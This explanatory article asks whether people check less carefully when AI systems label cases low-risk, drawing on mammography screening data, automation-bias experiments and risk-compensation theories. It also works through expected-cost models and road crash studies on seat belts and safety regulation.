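# Do people take less care when an AI system labels something low-risk?

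## What a low-risk label changes, and what it leaves alone

A low-risk label is a mark, a score or the absence of an alert from an automated system, indicating that a case, task or place is probably not hazardous. Hospitals, police forces, carmakers and software teams use such labels mainly to save attention, since nobody can examine everything closely. The danger is that people come to check too little and miss hazards that the system also missed.

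Radiologists in Germany's national breast cancer screening programme read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, nearly all of which show no cancer. Some use software that tags scans as "normal" before they read them and lists the tagged scans in a separate tab so that they can get through them quickly. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal. Radiologists still had to read the tagged scans. In the group where at least one of the two readers used the software, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans. That count doesn't show how many cancers the readers missed, or whether they would have found more without the tag.

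A tag is usually based on a numerical score. The German software scores each scan from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 and tags those below a threshold. The developers set the threshold so that about 60% of scans would get the tag. A higher threshold would tag more scans, including more with cancer. Other systems show the score itself, sort it into bands such as low, medium and high, or colour an area of a map green.

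When people know an alarm system is running, its silence is also a low-risk label. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous medicine on the list. The students missed 8.3% of the dangerous prescriptions when a correct alert appeared, 49.1% when there was no alert system, and 77.8% when the system was running but failed to flag the dangerous medicine, although the experimenters had told them to double-check everything against a drug reference. Silence was not the only difference in that last condition, because the system also raised one false alarm per patient, which may have drawn some attention away.

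### Why a label is not a seat belt

A seat belt restrains a driver in a crash whether or not the driver is thinking about it. Engineers can therefore estimate what a protective device would achieve if people didn't change how they drove. The traffic-safety site Science Serving Society gives the example of a new guardrail design that cuts a driver's chance of dying on impact by 10%. That 10% is the engineering effect for drivers who hit the guardrail. If people drive differently because of the guardrail, the real effect will be above or below 10%.

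A label has no such engineering effect. A tumour is the same size after software tags the scan, but the radiologist's belief about it may change, and with it the time and attention the scan gets. A label can help or harm only by changing what people do, whereas for a guardrail changed behaviour is a side effect. Some products can affect safety in both ways. Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. It can prevent some crashes directly, but a driver may also take its smooth running as a sign that the road needs little watching.

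In a wrongly labelled case, then, a person's protection consists of whatever care remains. Two rates make this exact. The *false omission rate* is the share of cases labelled low-risk that do contain the hazard: if 10 out of 10,000 scans tagged "normal" show a cancer, it is 0.1%. The *catch rate*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real hazards that a person, or a person with a system, finds: a radiologist who finds 8 of those 10 cancers has a catch rate of 80% on the tagged scans. For *N* labelled cases, a false omission rate *f* and a catch rate *c*,

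missed hazards = *N* × *f* × (1 − *c*).

With the numbers just given, the radiologist misses two cancers. Suppose the tag makes the radiologist read faster, and the catch rate on tagged scans drops to 50%. The radiologist now misses five, three more than before. The tag is then worth using only if the time it frees leads to more than three extra finds among the untagged scans, or to some other gain that people value as much. If the radiologist stops looking at tagged scans altogether, *c* is zero and the radiologist misses all ten cancers. But if *f* were a hundred times smaller, skipping them all would mean missing one cancer in 100,000 tagged scans, and few people would call that reckless.

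Both rates are hard to measure. The German figures give a false omission rate of at least 1.3 per 10,000, a minimum because it counts only the cancers that somebody found. Catch rates depend heavily on how long researchers wait for missed cases to surface. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, in which the first human reader caught 43.7% of cancers and the AI system caught 54.1%. Those readers had no low-risk label that could have made them less careful. Some of the cancers counted over so long a period were presumably faint or absent on the original image, so a low catch rate need not mean carelessness.

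A scan that software wrongly labels low-risk may well be hard for people to read too, and a radiologist might miss the cancer in it however carefully they look. To measure the label's effect, researchers need to know how people do on the same cases without it.

### Feeling safer and checking less

*Risk compensation* means taking less care, or more risk, because one feels better protected. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* gives the standard example of a driver with a seat belt and an airbag who drives faster, giving up some of the added safety to save time. Hedlund's survey of the subject, the Haddon Memorial Lecture of 2000, describes risk compensation as a hypothesis that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. Researchers call the share of a measure's expected benefit that is lost this way the *offset*. A stronger hypothesis, *risk homeostasis*,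 holds that people adjust their behavior until their risk returns to a level they accept.

People seem to respond more to feeling safe than to actual protection. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had adults wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and presented the headgear only as a mount for the tracker. Those in the helmet scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, even though a helmet offered no protection in the tasks. This is a single experiment with an artificial task, and it does not show how people ride bicycles. It is relevant to labels because a label can make people feel safer without protecting them. If people respond only to real protection, a label should not change their behavior.

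*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants, as when an airline pilot stops glancing at the instruments that would show an autopilot drifting off course. The term implies that there is a right amount of checking, and researchers disagree about how to judge whether someone has fallen short of it. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that some researchers call behaviour complacent only if an error has followed. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular, because it defines a behaviour partly by its assumed result. It would also mean that a pilot who never looks at the instruments, but is lucky, isn't complacent. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they should, which is fairer but requires someone to work out how often they should check.

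People can compensate knowingly, and it can be sensible to do so. A radiologist who knows that tagged scans rarely contain a cancer, and decides to give them 15 seconds instead of 30, is compensating, and 15 seconds may be the right amount. Complacency is by definition a lapse, and people can be complacent without feeling especially safe. It occurs mostly when people have several things to do at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. A second radiologist might therefore intend to read every scan in full but, with a long list and a ringing telephone, check the tagged ones less carefully. Both radiologists could miss the same faint tumour. Accurate figures on how often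 the tag is wrong might change what the first one does, but would probably do little for the second, who needs fewer interruptions or a shorter list.

The two are hard to tell apart in practice. People have limited attention, and Merritt and colleagues note that moving it away from a highly reliable system may be rational. An outside observer can see only that the person is looking at the system less.

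### Errors of omission and commission

*Automation bias* differs from complacency in that it concerns the decision rather than the checking. It means giving an automated system's output more weight than it deserves, as when a doctor feels a suspicious lump but sends the patient home because the screen shows a low risk score. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on experiments with simulated flight and other tasks, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake that can follow. An *omission error* is missing a hazard because the system did not flag it, as when the students missed dangerous prescriptions because the alarm stayed silent. A *commission error* is acting wrongly because the system prompted it, as when the same students withheld a safe medicine after a false alert.

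The main danger of low-risk labels is omission errors. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) describe how one might happen. A usually reliable system confidently predicts a low risk of cancer for a patient unlike those in its training data, instead of declining to answer, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. They also cite a report that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. The prescribing experiment did not support this. False alerts raised commission errors by 56.9 percentage points over the condition without alerts, while failures to alert raised omission errors by 28.7 points. However, the students in that experiment were never explicitly told that a case was normal, which may persuade people more than the absence of an alert.

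People can also miss a problem after looking at the evidence for it. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information that contradicted it, an effect researchers call looking but not seeing. Eye movements and reading times therefore measure only part of a label's effect on care.

### Three questions about any label

Three questions need separate answers: whether people take less care when the label appears, whether the drop in care is too large, and whether people with the label get better or worse results overall than people without it.

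People plainly do relax their checks on purpose. In interviews by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, regular users of generative AI said they looked less closely at its output when little was at stake, which is often a good use of their time. Whether care has fallen too far depends on the price of a mistake. A simple rule is that a check is worth making when

*f* × *c* × *L* > *k*,

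where *L* is the harm that a catch would prevent and *k* is the cost of the check, with *f* and *c* as before. At a false omission rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 80%, checking a labelled case pays if a miss does more than 1,250 times as much harm as the check costs. A missed cancer easily clears that bar against half a minute of a radiologist's time. A clumsy sentence in an internal email does not. People's own sense of whether they have checked enough is a poor substitute for this sum: when Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people review a coding agent's work, the participants were often highly confident while missing defects that no failed test had exposed.

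A system that works well rarely gives wrong low-risk labels, so researchers who want to count misses usually have to plant them. Some use sham AI, which is output they choose themselves and present to participants as coming from an AI system. One of Skitka's experiments used planted errors in a flight simulation, and it shows how the three answers can differ. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events. The aid was right about 88 events, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The students with the aid were told that it could fail and that the gauges and map could not.

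Students with the aid were much less vigilant on the 6 silent events, missing 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The two groups did about equally well on the joystick task, so the time saved did not improve performance there. Overconfidence in the aid does not fully explain the result, because students thought on average that it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. The overall pattern looks more like complacency than compensation, although students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map missed more events.

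Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was correct, but a little over 2 fewer where it failed to announce an event and about 4 fewer where it gave a wrong instruction. If every event counts equally, they were better off with the imperfect aid, even though they were less vigilant. On these averages, the aid stops being worth having once missing an unannounced event does a little over three times as much harm as any other mistake.

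## Theories of how much care people take

Students in Skitka's flight simulation watched their gauges less when they had an automated aid, but still got more events right than students without one. Other people might take so much less care that the aid did them no good. Traffic researchers have argued about the size of this effect since at least 1938, when Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn the shorter stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. In 1949 Smeed agreed that drivers would nearly always tend to respond this way, but saw no reason why this should always cancel the whole benefit. Evans (1991) quotes both in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, and later theories disagree on much the same point.

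### What an offset measures

Suppose a measure should cut injuries on a road from 100 a year to 60, and the count falls only to 70. The expected benefit was 40 fewer injuries and the actual benefit is 30, so the share lost to changed behaviour is

offset = (40 − 30) / 40 = 25%.

An offset of 0% means behaviour has made no difference, and an offset of 100% means injuries are back at 100 a year. Above 100%, people are worse off than before the measure. A negative offset means they gained more than the engineers expected.

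Evans uses a "feedback parameter", which is the same number with the sign reversed, here −0.25. Evans avoids the term "risk compensation" because it names a cause before anyone has shown what the cause is. That objection seems fair, since a 25% offset could come from drivers who deliberately speed up, drivers whose minds wander, or an engineer who overestimated the measure's effect.

### Peltzman: drivers trade safety for speed

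Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote the best-known early treatment of this idea, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits the first version to Lave and Weber in 1970. Peltzman studied equipment that American regulators began to require in the 1960s, such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

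Peltzman and Strong recount in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that a research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the regulation and couldn't find any benefit. After seeing this result, Peltzman looked for an explanation in how drivers had responded.

Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes the resulting model, in which drivers are fully rational and want "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. Greater intensity brings a higher chance of dying. Safety equipment reduces the danger added by each extra bit of speed, so drivers choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of a thing when its price falls. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, calls this a "demand for risk".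 The phrase is a little misleading, because drivers in the model want the speed and only accept the risk.

Suppose the risk of death rises in proportion to driving intensity, and new equipment cuts the risk at any given intensity by 20%. A driver who changes nothing gets the full 20% reduction. One who drives 10% more intensely faces 0.8 × 1.1 = 88% of the old risk, which offsets 40% of the reduction. At 25% more intensity, the risk returns to its old level, and above that it is higher than before. Peltzman's theory does not determine how much more intensely people will drive, and Vrolix notes that Peltzman acknowledged the response could be trivial or substantial. The complete offset was a finding from death records, and a reader can reject it and still accept the theory.

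Vrolix also describes a later version by Dulisse, which treats safety equipment rather like a pay rise. The driver gets some extra safety for free, trades part of it for other things and probably keeps the rest. So the driver takes more risk than the engineers assumed, but is still likely to be safer than before. Drivers can trade safety for things other than speed. Orr, another economist in this tradition, included driving when tired, driving in bad weather and letting small children stand in the front seat. Somebody checking scans or software would mainly trade the extra safety for time.

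In Peltzman's model, drivers weigh only their own chance of dying. Driving faster with a seat belt on can be sensible for the driver but bad for people overall, because the faster car endangers pedestrians and the belt doesn't protect them. Low-risk labels often benefit one person and put another at risk in the same way. When a radiologist reads scans labeled low-risk more quickly, the radiologist saves time and the patient faces more risk.

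Evans doubts that drivers calculate like this. In models of the rational driver, people usually want to save time, but Evans mentions a survey in Kuwait which found that 30% of car occupants in August were driving around just to keep cool. It is also hard to picture a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. These are good objections to the model as a description of how drivers think, but they are weaker against the prediction that people in general will take less care when carelessness becomes less dangerous, because that requires only a few people to respond a little.

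### Wilde: a target level of risk

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made the stronger claim, risk homeostasis. In the long run, according to Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, the accident rate depends on one factor only, the target level of risk in the population. This is the amount of risk that people accept in return for what they get from taking it. Four expectations set it:

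- the benefits of risky behaviour, such as time gained by speeding
- the costs of risky behaviour, such as fines and repairs
- the benefits of safe behaviour, such as a discount on insurance
- the costs of safe behaviour, such as lost time or an uncomfortable belt.

In the rest of the theory, people compare the risk they perceive with their target and adjust what they do until the two match. Their actions determine how many accidents happen, which in turn affects how much risk people perceive. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this to the heating in a house. An insensitive thermometer or slow heating makes the temperature fluctuate, but the average stays the same until somebody changes the setting. The same article gives the example of a cigarette half as deadly as today's. If smokers limit themselves only to stay healthy, they will smoke twice as many and be in as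 much danger as before.

The offset is therefore about 100% for any measure that doesn't change the target level of risk. Wilde advises changing the four expectations that determine the target, above all by rewarding people for avoiding accidents.

The ILO Encyclopaedia allows an exception when people consistently misjudge risk. Actual risk can then stay above or below the target, just as a house stays too cold if its thermometer always reads too high. A low-risk label that people trust too much causes this kind of error. They feel that they are below their target when they are not, so they take less care and end up with more real risk than they chose. Experience should in theory correct them, but radiologists in the German screening programme had little feedback to learn from. They found only about one cancer in every 7,700 scans tagged "normal", and a cancer they missed might surface years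 later in another clinic, if at all. A misjudgement could therefore last for a whole career.

Vrolix describes a related model by Klebelsberg that centres on this mismatch. Klebelsberg separates objective safety from subjective safety, which is how safe people feel. Traffic gets safer when objective safety rises faster than subjective safety, and more dangerous when subjective safety rises faster. For instance, clearing the view at a junction makes the junction objectively safer, but drivers may then drive through it so fast that crashes increase.

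### Adams: the risk thermostat

The geographer John Adams drew a looser version of the same loop and called it the risk thermostat. In his model, described in *Risky Business* (Adams, 1999), everyone has some propensity to take risks, which varies from person to person and rises with the rewards. People balance this propensity against their perception of danger, which comes from their own accidents and other people's. For example, a driver going into a bend weighs the rewards of speed, such as getting to church on time or impressing a friend, against fears ranging from embarrassment to death, while judging the ice, the camber and the brakes.

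Adams is more sceptical than Wilde about measuring any of this. Adams (2016) argues in *Risk and Culture* that "all risk is perceived", because risk concerns the future and the future exists only in the imagination. Culture influences what people imagine. Adams borrows four outlooks from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and colleagues: individualists, who want to be left to take their own chances; hierarchists, who trust rules; egalitarians, who treat things as dangerous until proven safe; and fatalists, who expect to have no say. On this view, two people who see the same low-risk label could respond quite differently, though Adams gives no way to predict by how much.

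Adams describes people living beside a busy road who complain that it is dangerous, and highway engineers who respond with a map showing few or no accidents there. He argues that the record is good because residents treat the road as dangerous. They forbid their children to cross, the old are afraid to cross, and fit adults cross quickly and carefully. A system trained on accident counts would presumably label the road low-risk, but the label would be accurate only as long as people kept taking this care.

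Adams also considers a lorry driver and a cyclist on the same road. The lorry can do great harm to the cyclist, who can do almost no harm to it, so the driver makes the more dangerous decisions but has less to fear from the consequences. Adams extends this to everyone who controls large risks to others, such as the people who decide how safe a product or workplace will be.

### Can anyone prove the theory wrong?

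Researchers broadly agree, as Vrolix reports, that road users adapt to some safety measures. The quarrel is about the target level of risk.

Evans rejects Wilde's theory mainly because most of the safety changes in Evans's review did not have an offset of 100%, and crash data count against the theory even more strongly. Any model built on perceived risk also has the problem that nobody can measure it. To use perceived risk to explain what drivers do, researchers need to observe it independently of the accidents they want to explain. Some tried to measure it from drivers' bodily responses in the 1960s, but apparently gave up. Evans points out that if researchers infer it from crash rates instead, they show only that crash rates are related to crash rates. If they concede that they cannot measure it, it has no place in a scientific explanation.

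Evans also doubts that people aim at any level of risk above zero. Some people sometimes seek out pain, but it doesn't follow that everyone has a preferred level of pain and seeks more when they have too little. Drivers may enjoy speed and accept the danger that comes with it. They also couldn't hold their risk steady if they wanted to. Driving is far more dangerous at junctions than between them, and drivers can do little to even this out, just as pilots can do little to make landing as safe as cruising.

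Defenders of Wilde's theory respond to the long fall in deaths per kilometre by saying that the theory concerns accidents per hour on the road or per head of population. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports no downward trend per head after allowing for periods of high unemployment, when people accept less risk. Defenders also say that when accident rates change and then drift back, the feedback loop is working with a delay. Wilde, Robertson and Pless, in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, give the example of countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Drivers were more cautious at first and accidents fell, until people found that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought.

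Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they let the theory fit any result. If a measure fails, that supports the theory. If it works for a while, people have not yet adjusted, and if it works for good, they may be misjudging the risk or may have changed their target level of risk. Evans complains that the theory is a "moving nebulous target" whose defenders gave up its observable consequences one by one. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, did test the theory experimentally in simulated driving, and reported positive support because some driving behaviours changed by more than enough to cancel the change in risk. But if people return to their target, an overshoot should count against the theory as much as a shortfall does, unless other behaviours make up the difference.

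The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a review in which every study found that incentives or feedback improved safety at work, at least in the short term. This evidence does not settle the matter either, because drivers would also respond to a bonus for safe driving under Peltzman's theory and nearly any other.

Two other critics, Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams, rejected Wilde's use of a report that people drive cars with airbags more aggressively. One theoretical reason to be wary of that example is an earlier argument by Lund and O'Neill, described by Vrolix, that drivers adapt to equipment when it gives them direct and immediate feedback. Drivers can feel the effect of better brakes at every stop, but they feel nothing from an airbag until there is a crash, and most never find out how well theirs works.

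The useful part of Wilde's theory for understanding labels is the feedback loop and how it can fail through a misleading signal, slow feedback or the wrong rewards. This part doesn't require that people return to a fixed level of risk.

### When compensation is likely

Hedlund's survey examines when people will compensate for a measure at all, and Vrolix summarises the answer as four conditions. As a rule of thumb, people are unlikely to compensate if they do not notice the measure (visibility), if it does not affect them physically or mentally (effect), if they have no reason to change their behaviour (motivation), or if somebody else tightly controls what they do (control).

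A low-risk label is among the most visible safety measures, because it is useless unless people notice it. By contrast, Evans gives the example of steel beams inside car doors, which most drivers don't know about and so cannot react to. Evans knew of no invisible safety change that had produced a measurable response. An alarm's silence is harder to notice than a green tag, but the medical students who missed more dangerous prescriptions when their alarm stayed silent knew it was running.

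Hedlund's effect condition covers changes to the task itself, to people's attitudes and to how much danger they perceive. A label works almost entirely by changing how much danger people perceive.

How much motive people have to take less care depends on the job. A radiologist with 80 scans still to read has a strong reason to hurry through those labeled low-risk, while one with a free afternoon has less reason to hurry and might read them all in full out of habit. Pay could also matter, since radiologists paid by the scan would have a stronger motive to hurry than those paid by the hour.

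Control is the condition that managers can change most. Drivers have a lot of freedom because police enforce most traffic laws only loosely. The German radiologists have less, since they must read every tagged scan but can decide how long to look. A nurse who must complete the same five-step checklist for every patient would have even less, although the nurse could still tick the boxes without much thought.

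Two of the six factors that Elvik proposed, which Vrolix also lists, point towards more compensation for labels. People adapt more to measures that make an accident less likely than to measures that make it less severe, and they adapt more when they gain something by it. A low-risk label describes likelihood, and people save time immediately if they take less care. Evans similarly observes that drivers respond more to the prospect of a $20 fine than to the relation between speed and their chance of being killed. Most people see a fine as a real possibility but think of death on the road as abstract.

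Feedback reduces care further. Failures among cases labeled low-risk are rare and often stay hidden, so a person who checks these cases will find nothing wrong hundreds of times in a row, and each check will make the previous one seem like a waste of effort.

These conditions imply that people will often take less care with cases labeled low-risk. They do not specify how large the effect is, and they fit deliberate choices better than lapses. Attention-based accounts of complacency address lapses, since a person's attention can drift away from a reliable system without any motive.

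### How much checking is sensible

None of these theories establishes when people have relaxed too much. To judge that, it helps to work out what a sensible person would do. *Safety Regulation and Value of a Statistical Life* (Autor, 2004) describes safety to economics students as a good that people get by giving up time, money and convenience. There is therefore a best amount of safety, and people can choose too much as well as too little.

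Suppose a person can spend *e* seconds checking a case. Each second costs *c*. The case contains a hazard with probability *p*, and missing it would do harm *L*. Checking finds hazards quickly at first and then more slowly, so that the chance of missing one after *e* seconds is exp(−*k*·*e*), where *k* measures how fast effort finds hazards. (The letters *c* and *k* have new meanings here.) The sensible person picks *e* to make the total expected cost as small as possible:

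total cost = *c*·*e* + *p*·*L*·exp(−*k*·*e*).

One more second costs *c* and saves *k*·*p*·*L*·exp(−*k*·*e*). It is worth going on until the two are equal, which happens at

*e* = (1/*k*) × ln(*k*·*p*·*L* / *c*),

or at zero if even the first second is not worth its cost. Take *k* = 0.1 per second, which means that each second finds about a tenth of the hazards still hidden, with *c* = 1 and *L* = 100,000.

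| Chance of a hazard | Best checking time | Share of hazards missed | Expected loss left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 seconds | 1% | 10 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 23 seconds | 10% | 10 | 33 |
| 0.01% | 0 seconds | 100% | 10 | 10 |

The fourth column is surprising because the expected loss remaining at the stopping point is always *c*/*k*, here 10, whatever the chance of a hazard. In a million cases of any of the three kinds, the sensible checker misses 100 hazards, which is 1% of 10,000, 10% of 1,000, or all of 100, depending on the kind.

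Now suppose a reliable label shows that a case has a 0.1% chance of a hazard instead of the usual 1%. If the checker still spent 46 seconds on it, the expected loss would fall from 10 to 1. A sensible checker spends 23 seconds instead, and the expected loss stays at 10. The reduced care offsets 100% of the possible reduction in loss, as Wilde would expect, but this checker has no target level of risk and is only avoiding wasted time. The total of checking time and expected loss still falls from 56 to 33. Spending 46 seconds would have reduced it only to 47.

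With *c* = 1, *L* is measured in seconds of the checker's time and equals about 28 hours of work. A missed cancer is surely much worse than losing that much time. Each tenfold increase in *L* adds 23 seconds to the best checking time. After one such increase, the best checking time is 23 seconds even for cases with a 0.01% chance of a hazard.

The complete offset depends on the exponential form and is not a general law. If the chance of missing a hazard were 1/(1 + *k*·*e*) instead, so that long checks kept finding hazards, the best checking times at 1% and 0.1% would be 90 and 22 seconds. The remaining expected loss would fall from 100 to about 32. It would have fallen to 10 with unchanged care, so taking less care would offset only 24% of that reduction.

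A fixed cost for starting a check can have the opposite effect, making the drop in care outweigh the drop in risk. In the exponential form used earlier, suppose that opening a file costs 30 before the reading begins. At a 0.1% chance of a hazard, the check is still worth making and leaves an expected loss of 10. At 0.05%, skipping the check has the lower total cost, and the expected loss rises to 50. Halving the chance of a hazard has therefore raised the expected loss from misses fivefold, yet the checker is acting sensibly, because the total cost has dropped from 63 to 50.

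So the size of an offset does not show whether people have been careless. They take too little care when they stop before the point that the true values of *p* and *L* would justify, and the model suggests two common ways this happens. One is trusting a label too much, which in the example below does more damage than trusting it too little. If the true chance of a hazard is 0.1% and the checker believes it is 0.01%, the checker does not look at all, and the total cost is 100 when it could have been 33. If the checker instead overestimates the chance by the same factor, believing it is 1%, the total cost rises only to 47.

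The other way is to count only part of the harm. A checker who counts only a tenth of *L*, like a lorry driver who has little to fear from a collision with a bicycle, will also spend no time checking. That choice is sensible for the checker, though bad for the patient. Better information about the label's error rate would not change it, but holding the checker accountable for misses might.

### A label for 10,000 cases

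Most decisions about labels affect many cases, and people take less care with some of them and may do better on others. Suppose 10,000 cases include 100 hazards, and an AI system labels 6,000 of the cases low-risk, including 6 of the hazards. With the numbers in the table, the ideal checker in the exponential model would spend 23 seconds on each case labelled low-risk and 55 on each of the others, instead of 46 on every case. That would save nearly 29 hours, and the checker would miss about one hazard with or without the labels.

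Real people miss more than that. Suppose they catch 80 of the 100 hazards without the label. With it, they take less care over the cleared cases and catch only 50% of the hazards there, but they spend some of the time they save on the other 4,000 cases and catch 85% of the hazards in those. They find 3 of the 6 wrongly cleared hazards and about 80 of the other 94. The total is about 83, slightly more than without the label, even though they are much less careful with most of the cases.

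The outcome depends heavily on how many hazards the label wrongly clears.

| Hazards wrongly cleared | False omission rate | Caught in cleared cases | Caught in the rest | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10% | 3 | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| 14 | 0.23% | 7 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| 30 | 0.50% | 15 | 59.5 | 74.5 |

If the label wrongly clears 30 hazards, people catch about 75, fewer than they did unaided, even though the label is still correct for about 99.5% of the cases it clears. Each wrongly cleared hazard moves from a group where people catch 85% of hazards to one where they catch 50%, which lowers the expected number caught by 0.35. The extra attention to other cases adds at most 5 catches, so the label's benefit disappears at about 14 wrongly cleared hazards (5 / 0.35).

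Those 5 finds are the least certain part of the calculation. If people spend the saved time on something else and still catch 80% of the hazards in the uncleared cases, each wrongly cleared hazard lowers the expected number caught, and the label's only possible benefit is the time it saves. If they skip the cleared cases altogether but catch 85% of the hazards in the rest, they catch 79.9 when 6 hazards are wrongly cleared, almost exactly as many as without the label.

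Even the offset is hard to define here, because a label has an effect only if people act on it. One could say that people should have kept their 80% catch rate in the cleared cases while reaching 85% elsewhere. They would then have caught 84.7, a gain of 4.7. They actually gained 2.9, so the offset is about 38%. But if people did better on the other cases only because they saved time on the cleared ones, a gain of 4.7 was never possible.

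The example also assumes that wrongly cleared hazards are as easy to see as any others, but a tumour too faint for the software may also be too faint for the radiologist. Suppose people find only 20% of the wrongly cleared hazards instead of 50%, with the other figures unchanged. Break-even then falls from about 14 wrongly cleared hazards to about 8. People would have missed some of the faint hazards even without a label, so lost care doesn't explain the whole shortfall. A second look at the cleared cases would still protect patients less than the radiologist's average catch rate suggests.

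Agreement between a person and a machine is also less reassuring when they tend to miss the same hazards. Suppose an AI system wrongly labels 14 of 100 hazards low-risk, and a reader working carefully misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 3 of the same hazards. If the system's 14 are all among the reader's 20, both will miss all 14. The reader can't tell these cases apart, because in each one the scan looks clean and the label agrees. If the mistakes do overlap, a reader who assumes they are unrelated will stop looking too soon.

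## What road crash records show

Crash records can show how much benefit a safety measure brought, but not how much it would have brought if people had kept driving the same way. Researchers need both numbers to estimate how much of the benefit was lost to less careful driving. Even the first number can be misleading, because careful people may be the first to buy safer cars, and roads and hospitals improve over the same years. Much of the debate over whether drivers compensate for safety measures is about how to separate these influences from changes in driving.

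### Peltzman's missing lives

Peltzman studied some safety equipment that drivers notice and some that they rarely think about. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels, penetration-resistant windscreens and dual braking systems. According to Robertson, Peltzman argued that regulation protected people inside cars, but that extra deaths among people outside them cancelled the gain. Peltzman (1975) put it more mildly in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a booklet from the end of that year, calling the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

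The estimated offset depends on the forecast of how many people would have died without the regulation. Suppose new equipment cuts deaths by 20%, from 62,500 to 50,000, and nobody drives any differently. A forecaster who puts the total without regulation 10% too low, at 56,250, will expect the equipment to save 11,250 lives but find only 6,250 saved. Less careful driving will then seem to have offset 44% of the benefit. If the forecast is 20% too low, it will seem to have offset all of it.

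Peltzman's forecast looks unreliable. Robertson rechecked the data and found numerous errors, and the model could not predict death rates even for the years before regulation. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated the model with richer data and concluded that the legislation had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting.

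But many researchers shared Peltzman's view that the standards had failed to save lives, according to *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984). *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) reports that most tests by economists have found some offsetting. Nearly all of those tests, though, used totals for whole countries, states, counties or cities, which don't show who was driving the safer cars.

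### Seat-belt laws

A law requiring seat belts is a better test because it puts belts on many drivers who would not have chosen to wear them. In *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, Lund and Zador (1984) observed drivers in Newfoundland, Canada, before and after such a law and compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland and did not change in Nova Scotia.

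Lund and Zador measured speed, stopping at amber lights, left turns in front of oncoming traffic, and the gap drivers left to the vehicle ahead. These changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers became relatively slower on four-lane expressways. Lund and Zador concluded that risk compensation "seems to have no merit" as an explanation of changes in deaths after such laws.

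That claim is a little too strong. The law got an extra 61% of drivers to wear belts. If those drivers had gone 5% faster, average speed would have risen by about 3%, which roadside measurements might well detect, but they could easily miss a rise of 0.6%. Drivers could also have taken risks that nobody measured, such as driving in a snowstorm.

Careless driving that roadside observers miss should still show up in road deaths. A belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belted drivers take more risks, more people outside cars should die. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), looked for this increase in 1983 to 1997 records from all 50 American states and Washington, D.C. Every state except New Hampshire brought in a general belt law during those years.

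Cohen and Einav found that a 1% rise in seat belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 0.13% and had no detectable effect on deaths outside them. A simple comparison seems to support Peltzman, because death rates among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were higher where more people wore belts. But death rates inside cars were higher there too, which is hard to blame on belts. Cohen and Einav think people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. To correct for this, they compared each state with itself over time and counted only the part of the rise in belt use that belt laws had produced. They argue that the date of a law depended mostly on politics, not on recent deaths.

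"No detectable effect" does not rule out a small effect. The central estimate for deaths among people outside cars was a fall of 0.04%, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.28% to a rise of 0.20%. Even a rise of 0.20% would cancel only around a fifth of the lives saved, because about 35,000 people a year died inside cars and only about 5,000 outside.

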